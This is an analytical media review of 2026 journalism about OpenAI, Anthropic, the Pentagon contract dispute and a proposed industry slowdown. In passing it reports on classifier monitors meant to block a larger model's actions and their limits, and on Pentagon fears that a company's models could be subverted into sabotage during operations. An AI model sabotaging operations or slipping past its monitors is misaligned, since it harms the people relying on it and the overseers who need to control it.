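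Field's report, *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (2026), clearly explains the advisory jury and how each claim failed. The line under its headline is less precise, because it describes the jury as dismissing "all charges". This was a civil case, so it involved claims rather than charges, and only the judge could dismiss them.

In a later essay, *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026), Field conceded that the testimony had legally "added up to nothing" but argued that it showed powerful people who could not deal honestly with one another. Her best example, which goes beyond office politics, is Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a safety review for a model. Another is Brockman's admission in his diary that Musk could "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him" if OpenAI became for-profit without him.

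"Proved" is too strong and "AI" is too broad, because the sworn testimony and private diaries are good evidence only about Altman, Musk and a few people around them. They reveal little about the leaders of Anthropic, who were not on trial, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appears mostly through his rivals' fears and gossip. The day after the verdict, Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) made much the same generalisation as Field.

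### "The vibes are off at OpenAI"

On 8 April, about three weeks before the trial, Field (2026) published *The vibes are off at OpenAI*, an analysis that tried to gauge the company's mood. She acknowledged that OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, but she also listed a run of bad or confusing news. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract that Altman admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy". It had dropped its video app Sora, reportedly telling its partner Disney only 30 minutes after the two had been working on it together, and had shelved a plan for sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Its Stargate data centre project "may have largely stalled". Fidji Simo, who ran applications and then the deployment of AGI, had told staff not to be "distracted by side quests".

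Among OpenAI's executives, Simo was taking medical leave, marketing chief Kate Rouch was leaving for health reasons, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap was moving to "special projects". The Information had broken the news of Simo's leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Fortune's Nusca had drawn a similar conclusion two days before Field in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team* (2026).

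These facts show a company changing its plans quickly and losing senior people, but they are weaker evidence about vibes. Illness does not show discontent, and dropping side projects can mean that leaders have finally made up their minds. To establish a mood, a reporter needs employees describing it or something like a staff survey, and Field's case rests mainly on announcements and other outlets' reporting. That evidence would have better supported a duller headline, such as "OpenAI looks unstable."

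Later events have favoured the duller version. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that Simo, Lightcap and Dresser had all left by mid-August, along with the heads of ethics and safety systems. One of its sources described the exits as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Field discussed them with Patel on his podcast, in *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. The winner was Brockman, who had gained so much authority that Robison's "one powerful executive" was no longer the only one.

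## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, 2024 to 2026

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's red lines

OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which Field later listed among the company's troubles, grew out of a failed negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

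Surveillance was the harder point. The New York Times, quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, reported that the Pentagon wanted to be able to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Data brokers sell this information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but it wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. It had some reason to worry, as Platformer pointed to an October 2025 lawsuit in which three labour unions accused the State and Homeland Security departments of using AI to monitor people en masse for their viewpoints.

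The talks collapsed on Friday 27 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic would be designated a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually keeps for foreign companies, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop its AI. Hegseth also said that no organisation doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. This ban went beyond his department's authority, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. His undersecretary Emil Michael later said the label was a precaution in case someone subverted the loyalties of Anthropic's models and caused sabotage during an operation. That evening Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal, which he said kept the same two limits.

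### Field's article of 2 March

People in the industry immediately asked why the Pentagon would grant OpenAI the limits it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. The following Monday, Field (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* that the Pentagon had not granted OpenAI those limits.

Field based her argument on the phrase "any lawful use". A source told her that every term in OpenAI's deal came down to whether a use was technically legal, so the contract would allow any mass surveillance that the law allows. To show that the law has allowed it before, Field described how intelligence agencies collected Verizon customers' phone records and took data in bulk from technology companies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agencies judged these programmes to be within the legal limits that OpenAI's contract cites. She also gave examples of what the Pentagon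 could lawfully do now, such as buying location data from brokers and using OpenAI's models to work out people's habits. Anthropic had wanted extra protection where the law is permissive, which a contract that forbids only illegal uses does not provide.

Field made the same argument about weapons. OpenAI had agreed that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, but only where law or policy required human control. Altman had spoken of "human responsibility for the use of force", while Anthropic wanted human oversight. She pointed out that someone can be held responsible after a strike without having reviewed it beforehand.

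Field's article refers early on to "sources", but it attributes nearly all its inside information to one person "familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies". Under The Verge's rules on background sources, this person cannot be a press officer speaking officially. They could still work at a rival lab and have a reason to criticize OpenAI's deal, and Field does not tell readers which side of the negotiations they were on. Her main argument does not depend on the source, however, because OpenAI had published extracts from the contract on Saturday.

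Field's best named source is Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and spoke to The Verge. Field took the other criticism, including a post by Miles Brundage, from public comments online. The only defence of the deal comes from OpenAI and the government.

Field quoted OpenAI's defence at some length. Its spokesperson Kate Waters said that the Pentagon had not asked for this kind of collection "and our agreement does not permit it", and that OpenAI's system could not be used on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Shoker replied that words such as "unconstrained" and "generalized" left room for exceptions and said "that's not a complete prohibition." Waters also said that intelligence work must comply with existing US law, which supported Field's argument.

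### How the article held up

The extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, support Field on the central point. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which makes the prohibition depend on the laws that worried Field.

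OpenAI responded to fears that the government would change the rules by saying that the contract referred to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published contract extracts date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023. But they cite "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence without dates, and no published sentence excludes later rule changes in general. Field reported OpenAI's response and objected that agencies can reinterpret an old law without changing its text.

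OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Field's source called the deal much softer than the one Anthropic was pushing for. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI was comparing its contract with Anthropic's original one, while the source was comparing it with what Anthropic had demanded in February.

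The terms changed on the day Field's article appeared. Altman had approached Michael to rework them, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The new wording ruled out "intentionally" using OpenAI's technology to spy on Americans in the United States, and explicitly covered personal information bought from commercial sellers. Axios said the earlier text named only "private information", which would have left purchased location and browsing data "up for grabs". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a further contract change to use OpenAI's services.

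OpenAI described the new wording as a clarification, which is accurate if Waters was right about the first version. It is more plausible that Field was right about a gap in that version and that the amendment closed it. Transformer had pressed two OpenAI employees on where the contract prohibited the analysis of purchased data, and neither identified a clause. One of them, Mulligan, conceded, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets".

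Field's claim that the Pentagon "didn't budge" was fair for Friday's contract, and the Times's account of the talks with Anthropic independently supports what her source said about bulk data. By Monday night, though, the Pentagon had accepted a restriction on that kind of data, at least when using OpenAI's tools. The restriction has its own loose words, such as "intentionally" and "deliberate", and nobody had formally signed it when Axios reported it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, still thought it a significant improvement, but said it did not address autonomous weapons. Field's criticism of that half of the deal therefore still stood.

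There is no evidence that her article caused the amendment, which Axios attributed to a widespread backlash. Nolan reported that many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Altman admitted that the deal looked sloppy and told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed", but he did not say that the first contract had allowed mass surveillance.

The weakest part of Field's article concerns OpenAI's technical safeguards. OpenAI planned to run classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and can block what it does. Field's source said the classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considered legal. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, and the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, said the answer depended on unpublished contract language. The source was more certain than the public evidence allows. The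 source argued more convincingly that a classifier cannot determine whether a request to summarise one person's posts is a single query or part of a programme covering millions, or whether a human approved a strike.

Transformer reached much the same conclusion as Field, but it quoted her source and Shoker at length, so its agreement on those points is not independent confirmation. It added the record of agencies buying data and the questions to OpenAI's staff.

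"Caved" is a judgement about OpenAI's motives as well as its contract. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary in the administration, called the deal a compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected", and said the same of an xAI agreement. Field mentions the xAI agreement only in passing, without its terms or a comment from xAI, although the company had apparently accepted what Anthropic refused.

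### The ban in court

Anthropic sued over the designation, and Field followed the case in short reports. The Pentagon argued in a filing that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" during a war if the company thought the military was crossing its red lines. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also rejected "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026).

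Lin's temporary order held off the ban while the case continued, so it did not finally settle whether the designation was lawful. It concerned how the government treated Anthropic and had no bearing on whether Field had read OpenAI's contract correctly.

### Reporting with Anthropic's help

Three months before the Pentagon dispute, Field (2025) profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team, with the company's cooperation, in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. The team, nine people in a company of more than 2,000, studies how Claude affects elections, jobs and people's emotional lives. Its leader, Deep Ganguli, said the team looked for "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

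Access to the team gave readers details they could not have got from its papers. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing it. Most of the team wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and products. Ganguli does not speak to Amodei regularly, though he meets the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, every month. These details suggest that the team has a good deal of freedom but uncertain influence, which is more interesting than the headline's heroic portrayal.

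The article also explains the team's main tool, Clio, which groups conversations with Claude by topic so that researchers can see what people use it for without reading individual chats. With Clio, the team found a network of bots making spam that Anthropic's classifiers had missed, and users producing explicit sexual stories. The missed spam was an embarrassment for Anthropic. The sexual stories are a mild example of an inconvenient truth, because they reflect worse on users than on the company. Clio cannot show what people do after a conversation ends, and Field quotes the team's acknowledgment of this in a paper.

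Field quotes no former employees, independent researchers or anyone else from outside Anthropic who could confirm or dispute Ganguli's statement that he has had "full buy-in from leadership, no matter what". She raises doubts herself, noting that companies like transparency until it hurts business, and that Anthropic was trying not to anger the Trump administration further, so an unwelcome report could upset a delicate balance.

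She also disclosed the restrictions on her visit. Press officers stayed with her throughout and refused to let her see the team's desks, or even a photograph of them with the screens blacked out. She had to take a researcher's word that the researcher had a tungsten cube on her desk. Readers were in the same position on larger matters, such as whether Anthropic had ever stopped the team from publishing something. Field had less access for her article on OpenAI's contract, with an unnamed source and no cooperation beyond a spokesperson's statement, but readers could compare her claims with the contract extracts.

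The Verge's October 2026 exclusive on Anthropic's new usage policy was easier to check because readers could soon compare it with the company's own summary, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October. The policy sets the rules for everyone who uses Anthropic's models, including businesses that build products on them. Most of the changes clarified existing rules. Anthropic gathered its restrictions on fake accounts and influence operations into one section and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

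The policy also barred abusive behaviour towards Claude, which CBS News put in its headline, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic said this would apply only in "extreme cases" where users were repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Early access to a policy lets readers learn sooner about something the company wants them to know. Enforcement is harder to report, because reporters cannot tell from the text how often Anthropic bans anyone or how it decides that cruelty has no purpose.

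### A safety pact or a cartel?

By the summer of 2026 the labs were discussing limits on how fast they developed AI. Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified slowdown in an essay about AI that designs its own successors. In July more than a thousand people in the industry asked the US government for a way to slow AI down. The same month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models from every company. Other AI leaders endorsed the proposal, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

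OpenAI then slowed some work on its own. In August The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* reported a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models it intended to release. The company was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened security.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the labs to pace themselves. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei, and 黄 (2026) summarised the details on the Chinese business site Huxiu in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*. Neither Amodei nor Altman wanted a complete halt. Each gain in capability would bring new safety requirements, and a lab that could not show a model was controllable should stop training it. Outside evaluators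 would work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees, so they could inspect training and safety incidents as well as finished models. The labs would follow common rules, and governments might later coordinate too.

Field's September article, *Is Big Tech's AI slowdown a safety pact or a cartel?*, features the heads of all four labs. Its title includes the main objection, that the slowdown could be a cartel. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict what they produce, usually to protect their profits. An agreement among the leading labs to develop AI more slowly looks similar from outside, whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement.

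黄 pointed out that only a few giants can afford permanent outside evaluation and constant monitoring, so the safety rules could push smaller competitors out of the market. Critics of the July letter had made the same complaint. A blunter criticism came from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote of the labs' leaders, "They could just stop", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

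The reply is that a lab that slows down alone loses its lead to the others. The July letter acknowledged that no company or country would slow down unilaterally, and Amodei and Altman both thought one company could not keep it up for long. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a lab can stop briefly, but it is not much of a test of whether one could stop for longer. The outside evaluators could also help by telling the public whether the labs were making their models safer or merely making fewer of them.

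Altman offered some evidence of sincerity by ruling out a stock market listing in 2026, which he called unwise while safety problems were piling up. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed the slowdown, but the company was still expected to begin marketing its shares as early as mid-October, according to a Reuters report that 黄 cited.

China is a problem for the plan whether or not the plan is a cartel. The economist Christian Catalini asked why Chinese labs would wait if American ones slowed down. Amodei answered that the United States should first widen its technical lead, which would give it room to slow down. Altman put more weight on safety rules shared by both countries.

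The choice in Field's headline is a little too simple, because companies can sincerely care about safety and still make an agreement that shuts out competitors. Evaluators inside the big labs might catch a company that cheats, but they would not make it cheaper for a newcomer to follow the rules. Hassabis's standards body could help with that if small companies had a say in the tests and could afford to take them.
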